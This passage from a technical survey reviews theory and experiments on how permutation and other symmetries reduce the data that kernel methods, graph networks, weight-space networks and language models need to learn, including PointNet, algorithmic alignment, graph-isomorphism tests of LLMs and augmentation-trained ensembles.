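Linear models are too simple to show savings anywhere near a factor of n!, so theorists turned to kernel methods, which can fit much more complicated functions. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods under some conditions, so the results are relevant to networks too.

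*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the linear result to kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions. Averaging the trained model over the symmetries again lowers the expected error, and the reduction has a positive lower bound if the data are noisy and the kernel can represent functions without the symmetry. Where the linear bound has n² − 2, this one has an "effective dimension", the mean square of the part of the kernel that averaging removes. The bound also holds for any other model that does at least as well as the averaged one.

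This proves a benefit but doesn't convert it into a number of training examples. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) make that conversion in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* by averaging the kernel. An ordinary kernel compares two inputs in the order given, while the invariant kernel compares the second input with every reordering of the first and takes the mean.

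The analysis assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the correct function is invariant under a group G with |G| elements. The ordinary kernel and the invariant kernel can approximate such a function equally well, so the entire gain comes from estimating it with less noise. With m examples, the invariant kernel has the same error bound as the ordinary kernel with m/ν examples, where ν is at most 1 and approaches 1/|G| as m grows. With enough data, the invariant kernel therefore acts as if it had up to |G| times as many examples, or n! times as many if G contains every reordering of n variables.

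How fast ν falls depends on how many functions are invariant at each degree. Any reasonable function on a sphere is a sum of components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies. At each degree there is a fixed number of independent components, and only some combinations of them are invariant. For six variables, the counts are:

| Degree, six variables | Independent components | Invariant ones | Fraction |
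|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1,716 | 15 | 1 in 114 |
| 20 | 19,481 | 83 | 1 in 235 |
| Limit | | | 1 in 720 |

From a small dataset, a learner can estimate only the low-degree components. A relatively large fraction of these are invariant, so knowing the symmetry rules out less. As the dataset grows, the learner can estimate higher-degree components, almost none of which are invariant. In the theorem, ν is the largest invariant fraction at any degree at or above a threshold that rises with m.

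For the group of all reorderings, the fraction approaches its limit slowly because some reorderings, such as swaps of two variables, move so few. The fewer variables a reordering moves, the higher the degree at which it starts to make a difference. Bietti and colleagues show that a smaller gain, of order (n/2 + 1)!/2, is possible at a much lower degree when n is large.

The theorem's guarantee of the full saving can require an enormous dataset. If the correct function is only as smooth as the kernel assumes, the number of examples, m, must exceed a constant times |G|^α, where α is greater than 1, so the required dataset grows faster than the number of reorderings, |G|. Smoother functions need fewer examples.

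Bietti and colleagues also ran an experiment with six variables. The correct answer for each input was the fraction of its 720 reorderings for which a certain weighted sum reached 0.7. They trained on 5,000 examples and compared kernels that were invariant under all 720 reorderings, under the six cyclic shifts, or under shifts within blocks of variables. The kernel with full symmetry saved the most data. This agrees with the theory, though the data were synthetic and they chose the size of the penalty using the test set.

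A second experiment, with twelve variables, showed that the data saving can appear later for a larger group. Shifts within six blocks of two variables form a group of 64 elements, and shifts within two blocks of six form a group of 36. The saving appeared later for the group of 64 because many of its elements move only a few variables.

Even the full factor doesn't make every function easy to learn. If the correct function is only Lipschitz, meaning its output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input, then in ten variables the error falls in proportion to m^(−2/11), with or without the symmetry. Halving the error therefore takes about 45 times as much data, and multiplying the effective number of examples by 10! lowers it only about 16-fold.

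### The best possible rate

Bietti and colleagues' results apply to a sphere. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended them to a much wider range of input spaces and symmetries. They found that the error of kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel is proportional to

(σ² V / m)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here σ² is again the noise variance, m is the number of examples, and s is the number of derivatives the correct function has. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space left after merging each orbit of inputs into a single point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that, up to a constant factor, no learning method can guarantee a lower error for all functions of this smoothness.

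Pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 fill a square of area 1. If their order doesn't matter, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2) are the same point, so we only need the pairs whose first number is the smaller one. These fill a triangle of area 1/2. For n numbers, the volume V shrinks to 1/n! in the same way.

For any finite group G whose elements, other than the identity, each change some inputs, V is the original volume divided by |G|. This has the same effect on the formula as multiplying m by |G|, so each example is worth |G| examples. Tahmasebi and Jegelka apply this to graphs with n nodes and weighted edges, where the gain from relabelling is a factor of n!.

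Relabelling merges only finitely many inputs into each point, so d stays equal to the dimension of the original input space. The exponent is therefore unchanged, and the error doesn't fall any faster as the dataset grows. A continuous symmetry can reduce d, which makes the error fall faster. For example, d falls by 6 if rotating and shifting a cloud of points in three-dimensional space doesn't change the answer.

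The rate is exact only in the sense that its upper and lower bounds match. The proof counts the invariant functions up to a given frequency, and the factor 1/|G| is accurate only at high frequencies. A learner that fits only simple functions therefore saves less, as with the polynomials. The matching bounds also require s > d/2. A ten-node graph with a separate weight for every entry of its matrix has d = 100, so the function being learned must have more than 50 derivatives. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary adjacency matrices, because their entries are only 0s and 1s and don't vary continuously.

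### A measurement on small rotation groups

These theorems concern kernels, and ordinary neural networks may not save data at the same rate. Adly (2026) tried to measure the rate directly in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, using an artificial task with a known symmetry. The inputs were points in a flat ring. Lines from the centre divided the ring into 2k equal sectors with alternating labels, so rotating a point by 1/k of a full turn never changed its label. The symmetry group so defined had k elements, and Adly used seven values of k between 1 and 12. A random 5% of the labels were wrong.

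All the models used the same fully connected network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The plain model applied it once to each point. The symmetric model applied it to all k rotated copies of the point and averaged the outputs, which made it exactly invariant. A control model also averaged over k rotations, but each step was 0.7 times the correct angle, so it had the wrong symmetry. A second control penalised large weights, to test whether any restriction of similar strength would help.

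Adly doubled the size of the training set from 50 up to 6,400 and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy:

| Rotations (k) | Right symmetry | No symmetry | Wrong symmetry | Saving from the right symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 |
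| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | 16 |

The theory predicts that the saving is proportional to k, which would give a slope of 1 on a log-log plot of the saving against k. The measured slope was 1.28, so doubling k multiplied the saving by about 2.4. The penalty on large weights had a slope of −0.04 and saved essentially nothing.

The slope estimate of 1.28 is very uncertain. Adly's 95% interval, from 0.92 to 2.05, treats the numbers in the table as exact. A wider interval, from −0.63 to 1.72, also allows for differences between training runs and includes zero. It comes from a smaller repeat of the experiment with an average slope of only 0.54, so it isn't strictly an interval around 1.28. In that repeat, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the required accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. A further run with more closely spaced training set sizes gave a slope of −0.82,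 with an interval too wide to show whether the slope is positive or negative.

Adly also changed the main measure after seeing the data. Adly originally planned to check whether the symmetric model needed fewer examples as k grew. But the task gets harder as the sectors get narrower, so all the models needed more examples, and Adly switched to comparing the plain and symmetric models by the ratio of examples they needed. Adly describes the study as exploratory for this reason.

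The wrong symmetry clearly hurt. From k = 3 to k = 8, the model with the wrong rotations needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the plain model, and at k = 12 it never reached 80%. Averaging over the wrong angles mixes points with different labels. Adly's abstract cites an interval of 0.79 to 3.26 to support this finding, but that interval compares the wrong symmetry with the right one, and the interval comparing the wrong symmetry with no symmetry includes zero. The counts in the table are better evidence, though they come from only five runs per cell.

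The symmetric model needed less data but didn't save computation, because it ran the network k times for every point. Training the plain network on rotated copies and averaging its predictions at test time gave exactly the same results as building in the symmetry.

This study used single points in a plane as inputs and did not test node relabelling. Its largest group has 12 elements, while a four-node graph has 24 relabellings. The results suggest that small networks can save data at roughly the predicted rate for small groups, but they give no indication of whether that rate holds for a group of 10! elements, the number of relabellings of a ten-node graph.

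### Symmetric functions can still be hard to learn

Sample complexity measures how many examples a learner needs, not how long it takes to find the right function. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) shows that some functions remain extremely hard to find even when the symmetry is built into the learner.

They use the statistical query model, in which a learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query the average of some quantity over the data, and each answer may be wrong by up to a set tolerance. This model covers gradient descent because a gradient is an average over the training examples.

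Each hard function is defined by a set of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The function outputs whether the number of nodes with those degrees is odd or even. In the triangle with a tail, the nodes have degrees 2, 2, 3 and 1. If the set contains only 2, the count is 2 and the answer is "even". If it contains 1 and 2, the count is 3 and the answer is "odd". Relabelling the nodes can't change the answer, because it doesn't change how many nodes have each degree.

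A graph network with one message-passing layer and a small fully connected network after the readout can compute any of these functions with at most on the order of n² parameters. But Kiani and colleagues prove that, on random graphs, the number of queries a statistical query learner needs to get its error rate below a small constant grows exponentially with a power of n. Averages provide almost no help because adding or removing one degree from the chosen set of degrees changes the answers for about half of the graphs, in no simple pattern.

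The difficulty is that a statistical query learner can't look at individual examples, not that data is scarce. Without noise, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 in n + 2 unknown bits, one for each possible degree from 0 to n and one that can reverse all the answers. A computer can solve these equations quickly, but it needs the individual examples to do so.

To test the result, Kiani and colleagues trained a graph network on 225 random graphs with 15 nodes each, using one of these functions with seven chosen degrees. The network had three graph convolution layers and more parameters than the task required, but it couldn't fit even the training data.

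Knowing the symmetry sometimes removes the difficulty of learning. If a function of n bits is invariant, meaning that reordering the bits never changes the answer, it depends only on the number of 1s. Kiani and colleagues put the number of queries needed to learn such a function at about √n. The difficulty remains for graphs because relabelling the nodes merges too few of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 10 × 10 tables of 0s and 1s, and dividing by 10!, the number of ways to order 10 nodes, still leaves more than 2⁷⁸.

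These are worst cases. Nobody expects a molecule's solubility, for example, to depend on whether it has an odd number of atoms with two or five bonds. Kiani and colleagues conclude that any guarantee of efficient learning must make assumptions beyond symmetry about the functions or the training. One such assumption is algorithmic alignment, which holds when the network's steps resemble those of a procedure that computes the answer.

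## Experiments with networks that had to learn that order does not matter

Theory can show how much a symmetry reduces the data a network needs under stated assumptions, but not how a particular network will perform on a particular dataset. Measuring that performance requires experiments, and most of them compare architectures that differ in more than their symmetry.

### Recognising shapes from unordered points

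A point cloud is a set of points on the surface of an object, such as a laser scanner might record. Like the nodes of a graph, the points have no natural order. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, trained networks to sort computer models of man-made objects into 40 categories, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Each input was a list of 1,024 randomly sampled points with three coordinates each. The researchers compared six ways of processing the list:

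| Method | Same weights for every point | Invariant to order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, unsorted points | No | No | 24.2% |
| Fully connected network, sorted points | No | Yes | 45.0% |
| LSTM, which reads one point at a time | Yes | No | 78.5% |
| Shared network, then attention-weighted sum | Yes | Yes | 83.0% |
| Shared network, then average | Yes | Yes | 83.8% |
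| Shared network, then maximum | Yes | Yes | 87.1% |

The fully connected network received all 3,072 coordinates as one list and classified fewer than a quarter of the objects correctly. Because the points are random samples, the 500th point may lie on the leg of one chair and on the back of the next, so the weights for that position have no consistent feature to detect.

Order invariance alone doesn't explain the ranking. Sorting the points makes the fully connected network exactly invariant, yet it scored 33 points below the LSTM, which is not invariant. The LSTM's advantage may come from using the same weights for every point. Shared weights can learn from all 1,024 points of every training object, about 10 million in total, while the weights for one position in a fully connected network learn from only one point per object, or 9,843 in total. Sharing also reduces the number of weights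 in a first layer of 64 units from 196,608 to 192.

Qi and colleagues point out that a slight movement of the points can also rearrange the sorted list, because no rule for sorting points in space is stable in general.

Networks with both properties did best, but their accuracy varied. Replacing the average with the maximum raised accuracy by 3.3 points, nearly as much as the 4.5-point gap between the LSTM and the weakest of the three invariant networks. It is therefore hard to tell whether the last few points came from symmetry or from a good choice of aggregator.

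Qi and colleagues also computed traditional shape descriptors, such as point density, and gave them to a fully connected network instead of the raw coordinates. The network reached 77.4% accuracy. A fully connected network can therefore classify these shapes fairly well when its inputs have a fixed meaning.

### When symmetry is not enough

An object's category can depend on a summary of its points, but many questions about graphs depend on how the nodes relate to each other. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) asked which architectures can learn to answer such questions from a reasonable number of examples. A fully connected network can represent anything a graph network can for inputs of limited size, so they looked for differences in what the networks learn.

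Their explanation is algorithmic alignment. A network consists of modules, such as a message function and a readout, each of which is a small fully connected network. Suppose that some algorithm computes the correct answer, and that replacing each of the network's n modules with one step of this algorithm makes the network compute that answer too. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn its step fᵢ to a chosen accuracy and with a chosen probability of success. The network aligns with the task at level M if

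n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M.

A small M means that a few modules are enough and that each learns an easy step. Xu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a network aligned at level M can learn the whole task from M examples, with an error larger by at most a constant factor.

Finding the shortest path in a graph is their main illustration. The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps an estimate of each node's distance from the start and improves all the estimates in rounds:

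new distance(u) = min over v of [distance(v) + cost(v, u)].

One round of message passing has the same form. The message function has to learn an addition, and the aggregator can learn to approximate the minimum. A fully connected network isn't divided into rounds and nodes, so it has to learn the entire loop as a single function.

They also calculate the size of the advantage for a simpler task, adding up the squared differences (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs of ℓ numbers X₁ to X_ℓ. Their bound on the number of examples grows with a measure of the function's complexity, to which each squared difference contributes 4. A graph network's message function only has to learn one squared difference, which the network applies to every pair, so its complexity is 4. A fully connected network has to learn each pair separately. With 25 numbers, there are 600 ordered pairs of different numbers, so the complexity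 is 2,400. In general, the bound for the fully connected network is larger by a factor of order ℓ².

This factor illustrates why sharing helps, but it compares upper bounds on the number of examples rather than the numbers the networks actually need. The theorem also assumes that the modules are trained one after another, each with the correct intermediate answers, which doesn't happen in practice. The proof further assumes that errors accumulate equally in both networks. If a graph network made a small error of the same sign on every pair, the sum of these errors would be about ℓ² times as large as a single one. Making the message function accurate enough to compensate could require more examples than sharing saves.

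The experiments don't depend on these assumptions. Xu and colleagues trained fully connected networks, Deep Sets and graph networks on four artificial tasks and tuned them all until they fitted the training data perfectly. The graph networks treated every pair of objects as connected.

| Task | Training examples | Generalised well | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the highest and lowest value of 25 treasures | 50,000 | Deep Sets (96%), graph networks | Fully connected (9%) |
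| Colours of the two treasures that are furthest apart | 60,000 | Graph networks (over 90%) | Deep Sets (21%) |
| Lowest cost of reaching and defeating a given monster | 200,000 | Graph networks with at least four rounds (94% or more) | All others |
| Whether some of six numbers add up to zero | 40,000 | A network built to check every subset (98%) | All others |

In the first task, the fully connected network's 9% accuracy is no better than a fixed guess. The values are random whole numbers from 0 to 100, and with 25 of them the difference is most often 97, so always answering 97 would be right about 9% of the time. The network fitted 50,000 training examples but learned nothing useful for new ones, even though the researchers tried versions with up to 16 hidden layers and up to 5,000 units per layer.

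When they sorted the treasures by value, the fully connected network's accuracy rose to 100%, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. But sorting also completes most of this task, because the answer is then the last value minus the first. Sorting helped much less with the point clouds, where no such simple rule existed.

Symmetry was enough for the first task because the highest and lowest values are summary statistics, which a network can compute by processing each object separately and then combining the results. Finding the furthest pair requires considering objects together, because distance is a property of two objects. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum f(x) + f(y) can't even indicate whether x and y are equal. If the sum were zero exactly when x = y, then f(x) + f(x) would be zero for every x, so f would always be zero, and the sum would also be zero for unequal objects.

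Deep Sets can still represent the furthest pair, because it passes the sum through a second network, but that network has to learn all the comparisons. Deep Sets scored 21%, well above the roughly 6% a fixed guess would score but far below the graph networks. Symmetry can't account for the difference, because both architectures are exactly invariant, but only the graph networks apply a shared function to pairs.

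The monster game is a shortest-path problem in which a trainer starts at a random location and must defeat a particular monster. Each fight takes effort equal to the distance travelled times the difference in level, so beating weaker monsters on the way can lower the total. The best route passes through three to seven other monsters. Graph networks with four rounds scored 94% and those with seven scored 95%, while those with fewer than four did not generalise well. Four rounds are enough because a network can search from both ends of the route at once and join the two halves.

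Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the accuracy of the four-round graph network by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets. The fully connected network failed to generalise, but node order may not have been an obstacle for it in this game. The data description numbers the monsters by level, so if the network received them in that order, its input was already sorted.

Even the graph networks failed the last task. Their steps don't match any simple solution, which explains the failure better than the problem's difficulty, the reason Xu and colleagues give. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently as the number of inputs grows, but six numbers have only 63 non-empty subsets to check. The network that succeeded passes each subset through an LSTM and takes the maximum over the subsets. It beat networks that are guaranteed to be invariant,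 even though its LSTM reads the numbers in sequence and its output can therefore depend on their order.

Symmetry was therefore enough for the summary statistic, but the furthest pair and the shortest path also required a network with the right steps. A gap between a fully connected network and a graph network on a relational task can't be attributed to permutation symmetry alone.

### Networks that read other networks

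A neural network's weights can be the input to another network. For example, researchers can train a small network to store an image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its brightness. A second network then receives the first network's weights and has to identify what the image shows.

These inputs have a permutation symmetry. If two hidden neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights and their biases, the network still computes the same function. In matrix form, reordering a layer's neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces its incoming weights W₁ with PW₁, its biases b₁ with Pb₁, and its outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Input and output neurons have to stay in place because they have fixed meanings, such as the horizontal coordinate.

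Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, compared networks with and without this symmetry on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They fitted a separate network to each picture, then trained the compared networks on 55,000 of these fitted networks. Each fitted network had four hidden layers of 32 neurons. The neurons can be reordered within their layers in (32!)⁴ ways, a number with 142 digits.

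| Classifier | One fitted network per picture | Ten fitted networks per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Transformer, trained with random reorderings | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| Equivariant network (DWS) | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| Equivariant graph network | 68.8% | 79.6% |

The accuracies are averages over three training runs. The transformer didn't respect the symmetry, and randomly reordering neurons during training raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points with one fitted network per picture and 0.2 points with ten. There are far too many possible orders to cover in training. Even with a new order of every training network in each of 300 passes through the data, the transformer would have received only 16.5 million orders in total.

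Fitting several networks to the same picture, each from different random starting weights, also provides more varied data. Using ten networks per picture raised the equivariant models' accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but the transformer's by only 1 to 2.

Symmetry probably explains only part of the gap of about 40 points. The transformer came from an earlier project, and the equivariant models also build in how weights, neurons and layers fit together. Shamsian and colleagues did not include a version of either equivariant model with only the symmetry removed.

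Their results for three-dimensional shapes show that equivariance does not guarantee good performance. They fitted networks to the same collection of objects that Qi and colleagues had used. With one network per object, the two equivariant models scored only 16% and 9%, whereas the simplest version of PointNet, which reads points directly, had scored 87%. With ten networks per object, the scores rose to 30% and 35%. Shamsian and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting caused by a lack of variety in the training data.

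Part of that variety comes from symmetries other than reordering. The fitted networks use the sine function as their nonlinearity, and sin(−x) = −sin(x), so reversing the signs of a layer's incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights does not change the network's output. DWS does not have this symmetry built in. When Shamsian and colleagues randomly reversed signs during training, its accuracy rose from 16% to 20% on the shapes and from 68% to 71% on the clothing, but fell from 39% to 31% on colour photographs.

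Later models do much better on the clothing pictures. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) compares five models that respect neuron reordering, with scores from 75.6% to 90.6%. The best of them first learned to reconstruct each picture from the weights of its network. Its encoder scored only 78.4% when trained directly as a classifier. Models with the same symmetry can therefore differ by 15 points for other reasons. The comparison includes no model without the symmetry, so it doesn't show whether a modern transformer would narrow the gap.

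### Changing little besides the symmetry

A cleaner test breaks the symmetry of one architecture and leaves almost everything else unchanged. Raj, Coyle and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy*, using a graph network designed for quantum computers but simulated on ordinary ones. The network had to predict which connections between five cities belong to the shortest round trip.

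Their network processes the connections one after another, and the order affects the result. In the equivariant version, renumbering the cities rearranges this order in the same way, so each city keeps its predictions. The other version uses a fixed order, so its predictions can depend on how the cities are numbered. The two versions had almost the same number of parameters (5,773 and 5,813), and the researchers trained both for the same number of passes through the data.

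On new examples, the equivariant version's loss was 32% lower with 500 training examples, 33% lower with 1,000 and 38% lower with 2,000, so the other version did not catch up when the training data quadrupled.

This is better evidence about symmetry than the comparisons between different architectures, but its scope is narrow. Five cities have only 120 orderings, each result averages three training runs, and the loss measures how well the network predicts individual connections, not the length of the resulting trips. The version with the fixed order is still a graph network that applies the same function to every city. A fully connected network does not share a function across cities, so the experiment measures only part of what it would have to learn.

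### Language models that read graphs as text

Language models receive graphs as text, such as a list of edges, so the node labels and the order of the edges can affect their answers.

Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, asked three language models whether two graphs were isomorphic, meaning the same up to relabelling. In half of the 800 pairs, the second graph was a randomly relabelled copy of the first. The other half were not isomorphic, but a quarter of these pairs still matched in their number of nodes, number of edges and list of node degrees. The researchers wrote the graphs in three formats and used either a minimal question or a prompt that defined isomorphism and explained that node labels are arbitrary.

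| Model | Different graphs identified | Relabelled copies recognised, minimal question | Relabelled copies recognised, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5–100% | 0–0.5% | 11.2–18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5–100% | 2.0–11.2% | 4.5–39.2% |

The near-perfect scores on pairs of different graphs mean little, because a program that always answered "non-isomorphic" would score 100% on them and 0% on the relabelled copies. Gemini almost always answered "non-isomorphic". Averaging the scores on the two kinds of pairs with equal weight gives accuracies from 49.8% to 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

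Telling the models that labels are arbitrary helped in some cases but also caused new errors. When GPT-4o-mini received graphs as adjacency matrices, the explanation raised its recognition of relabelled copies from 0.5% to 18% but lowered its accuracy on different graphs from 100% to 91.5%. Llama recognised 39.2% of the copies in one format and 4.5% in another, although both formats contain the same graph.

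A program that compared the outputs of an invariant message-passing network would recognise all the copies, but it might also mistake some different graphs for copies.

The test can't show that relabelling caused the errors, because Thushalika and colleagues never gave the models two identical graphs with identical labels. A model biased towards answering "non-isomorphic" might have rejected those as well. They also required the answer to the fuller prompt to be a single label, with no intermediate steps, and didn't test a reasoning mode. Matching two 20-node graphs without writing anything down is hard for a person too. The low scores show that these models fail under these conditions, but they don't show that language models in general can't solve the problem.

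*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a wider range of problems and separated the effects of node labels, edge order and text format. It used 49 kinds of graph problem from the Erdős benchmark, with 100 graphs for each, and compared three pairs of models. Qwen (3 and 7 billion parameters) is a general-purpose model. G1, in the same two sizes, is Qwen after further training on Erdős problems. The larger gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion parameters) had no special training on graphs but could reason before answering.

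To isolate the effect of labels, Herbst and colleagues relabelled every graph in ten random ways and re-sorted the edges each time. G1 lost more accuracy than Qwen, in some cases probably because its training data contained a shortcut. One type of problem uses graphs whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the benchmark's solutions, the first group always consisted of the nodes numbered 1 to x and the second of the rest. A model could use this pattern without examining the edges, but random relabelling removes it.

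G1 was more stable than Qwen by another measure, as its numerical answers varied less across the ten versions of a graph. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mostly to G1's higher accuracy, since a model that is always right gives the same answer for every labelling. But on some of the hardest problems, G1's outputs varied less even though its accuracy had barely improved, so consistency alone is not evidence that a model has learned to solve a problem.

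Unlike relabelling the nodes, shuffling the edge list can increase the amount of work a model has to do. In a sorted list, many of a node's neighbours appear side by side, but in a shuffled list the model has to search the whole text for them. Shuffling hurt G1 the most on average. It hurt performance less in a format that lists each node's neighbours together, where they stay together even after shuffling.

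The text format also affected the smaller models more. Across four ways of writing the same edges, accuracy on a typical problem had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for G1, 6 for Qwen and 3.5 for the largest gpt-oss model. That model averaged 88% in three of the four formats. It was also much slower, taking about 32 seconds per request on a single graphics processor, compared with about 1 second for the larger Qwen model. The models differ in size, training and reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the largest one more stable.

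### Adding symmetry to a language model

Some designers have tried to give language models part of the missing symmetry. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) added a graph network to the 7-billion-parameter version of G1. The new model, GREG, receives a list of nodes as text but no list of edges. Instead, the graph network processes the edges and adds information about each node's place in the graph to the corresponding part of the text. A filter on the attention scores also limits how far apart in the graph two nodes can be and still attend to each other.

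When the researchers reordered the nodes and shuffled the edge lists of the Erdős problems, G1's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while GREG's held up. The comparison favours GREG in one respect, because GREG doesn't receive a written edge list and so can't be affected by shuffling one. G1's 15-point drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of relabelling alone.

GREG as a whole is not equivariant, because it still reads the nodes in sequence and their names still affect its calculations. When Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues replaced the familiar node numbers with hexadecimal strings, both models lost much of their accuracy, although GREG kept more of it. Even GREG's graph network is only approximately equivariant. It assigns random numbers to the nodes to help tell similar ones apart, then averages the results over several random draws. The average over all possible draws is equivariant,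 but the average over a few can change when the same random numbers land on different nodes.

Leaving out the edge list also reduces the number of tokens, a benefit unrelated to symmetry. For test graphs with 2,000 nodes, the edges would take up about 58,000 tokens, compared with 11,000 for the nodes. GREG could still handle graphs of this size, while the text-based models exceeded their output limits.

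An exact guarantee that order does not matter requires deeper changes. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, describes Set-LLM, a language model that Beni Egressy and Jan Stühmer designed to treat part of its input as an unordered set. According to the review, Set-LLM obtains this guarantee only by replacing the position encodings and the mask that hides later tokens with versions made for sets.

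A model that treats a graph's edges as a set ignores their order, but its output can still depend on how the nodes are labelled. For example, swapping labels 1 and 4 turns the edges 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4 into 2-4, 3-4, 2-3 and 1-3. This is a different set of edges for the same graph, so a model that processes "1" and "4" differently can give a different answer.

By late 2026, most of the language models in these experiments were small or several generations behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The models also couldn't run code in these experiments. A model that can run code may not need the symmetry, because it only has to copy the edges of two graphs correctly into a standard isomorphism program, whose answer doesn't depend on the labels.

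## Getting symmetry from augmentation, averaging or sorting

An ordinary network can gain some or all of the symmetry without equivariant layers. A designer can relabel the training graphs at random, average the network's outputs over several node orders, or put every graph into a standard order first.

### Training on random relabellings

Augmentation trains a network on relabelled copies of its data. Each time a graph comes up in training, the program draws a random permutation matrix P and gives the network PAPᵀ and PX. P also reorders the correct answers if there is one per node, but a single answer for the whole graph stays the same. The network's design doesn't change, and a prediction still takes one forward pass.

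Randomly reordering the training inputs makes the loss penalise a network that treats different orders differently, but it doesn't make the symmetry exact. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, expect a network trained this way to be only approximately equivariant, and only towards the end of training and on inputs that resemble the training data. Training also still has to search the same large space of functions. Random reordering barely helped Shamsian and colleagues' transformer.

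In the linear unit with six weights, one for each possible edge of a four-node graph, augmentation can keep the weights equal or make them unequal, depending on which matrices each training step uses. Suppose all six weights start at 2, so the unit returns 8 for the triangle with a tail, when the correct answer is 4. Each position holds an edge in 8 of the 12 matrices that describe this graph, so a gradient step on all 12 lowers every weight by the same amount. A step on one randomly chosen matrix changes only the four weights whose edges are present, which makes the weights unequal. Later steps can make the weights equal again here because weights of 1 give the correct answer for every order, but a larger network on a harder task has no such guarantee.

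Theorists have proved that, for linear models, training on fully augmented data is equivalent to building in the symmetry. According to *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), nobody had established this for networks with nonlinear layers. Earlier work by Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth on such networks gives only local guarantees.

Random augmentation can be slow to produce symmetry, even in a linear model. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) analyses least squares with rotated data and finds that the symmetry error falls nearly as the inverse square root of the number of random rotations, so making the error ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many. A carefully chosen set of rotations makes the fitted model exactly invariant.

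The same trick works for relabelling when the model is linear in one feature per node. Least squares uses only averages of single features and of products of two features, so a set of orders that sends each pair of nodes to each pair of positions equally often gives the same fit as all n! orders. For 11 nodes, 110 orders are enough, instead of 39,916,800. The shortcut doesn't work for a nonlinear network, which can depend on combinations of many nodes.

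### Ensembles of augmented networks

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. If the networks are trained with augmentation, the averaged prediction can be symmetric even when no individual network is.

The reason is the equivariance of training, which Li and colleagues established for fully connected networks. With L[S] again as the function learned from a training set S, and g as a relabelling, the argument for a task with one answer per graph has three steps:

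1. Let S contain every relabelled copy of every training graph. Applying g to all of them produces the same collection, so gS = S.
2. Because training is equivariant, L[gS](gx) has the same distribution as L[S](x).
3. Therefore L[S](gx) has the same distribution as L[S](x), and so the same mean.

The mean output over all random initializations is therefore exactly invariant throughout training and for every input, including graphs unlike any in the training data.

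Gerken and Kessel proved this for infinitely wide networks trained on every transformed copy of the data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* extends the result to networks of any width and to training that draws a random transformation at each step, which avoids listing all n! copies. The result requires that the starting weights have a symmetric distribution, as Gaussian draws do, and that the architecture allow every transformed version of its weights. Fully connected networks meet the second condition. An image network with lopsided filters can fail it for quarter-turns, because the architecture doesn't allow the rotated filters.

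*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. This distribution can be symmetric even when the weights drawn from it are not, for example if the six weights of the linear unit are drawn independently from one distribution. If the distribution's parameters start out symmetric, gradient descent on augmented data keeps them symmetric, so the model is equivariant throughout training.

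*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, at infinite width, the mean predictions of an ensemble trained with augmentation converge to those of an ensemble of group convolutional networks, which are equivariant, up to small corrections that depend on the learning rate. A group convolutional network keeps a copy of each feature for every element of the symmetry group. Relabelling n nodes would require n! copies, so this is a different model from a message-passing network.

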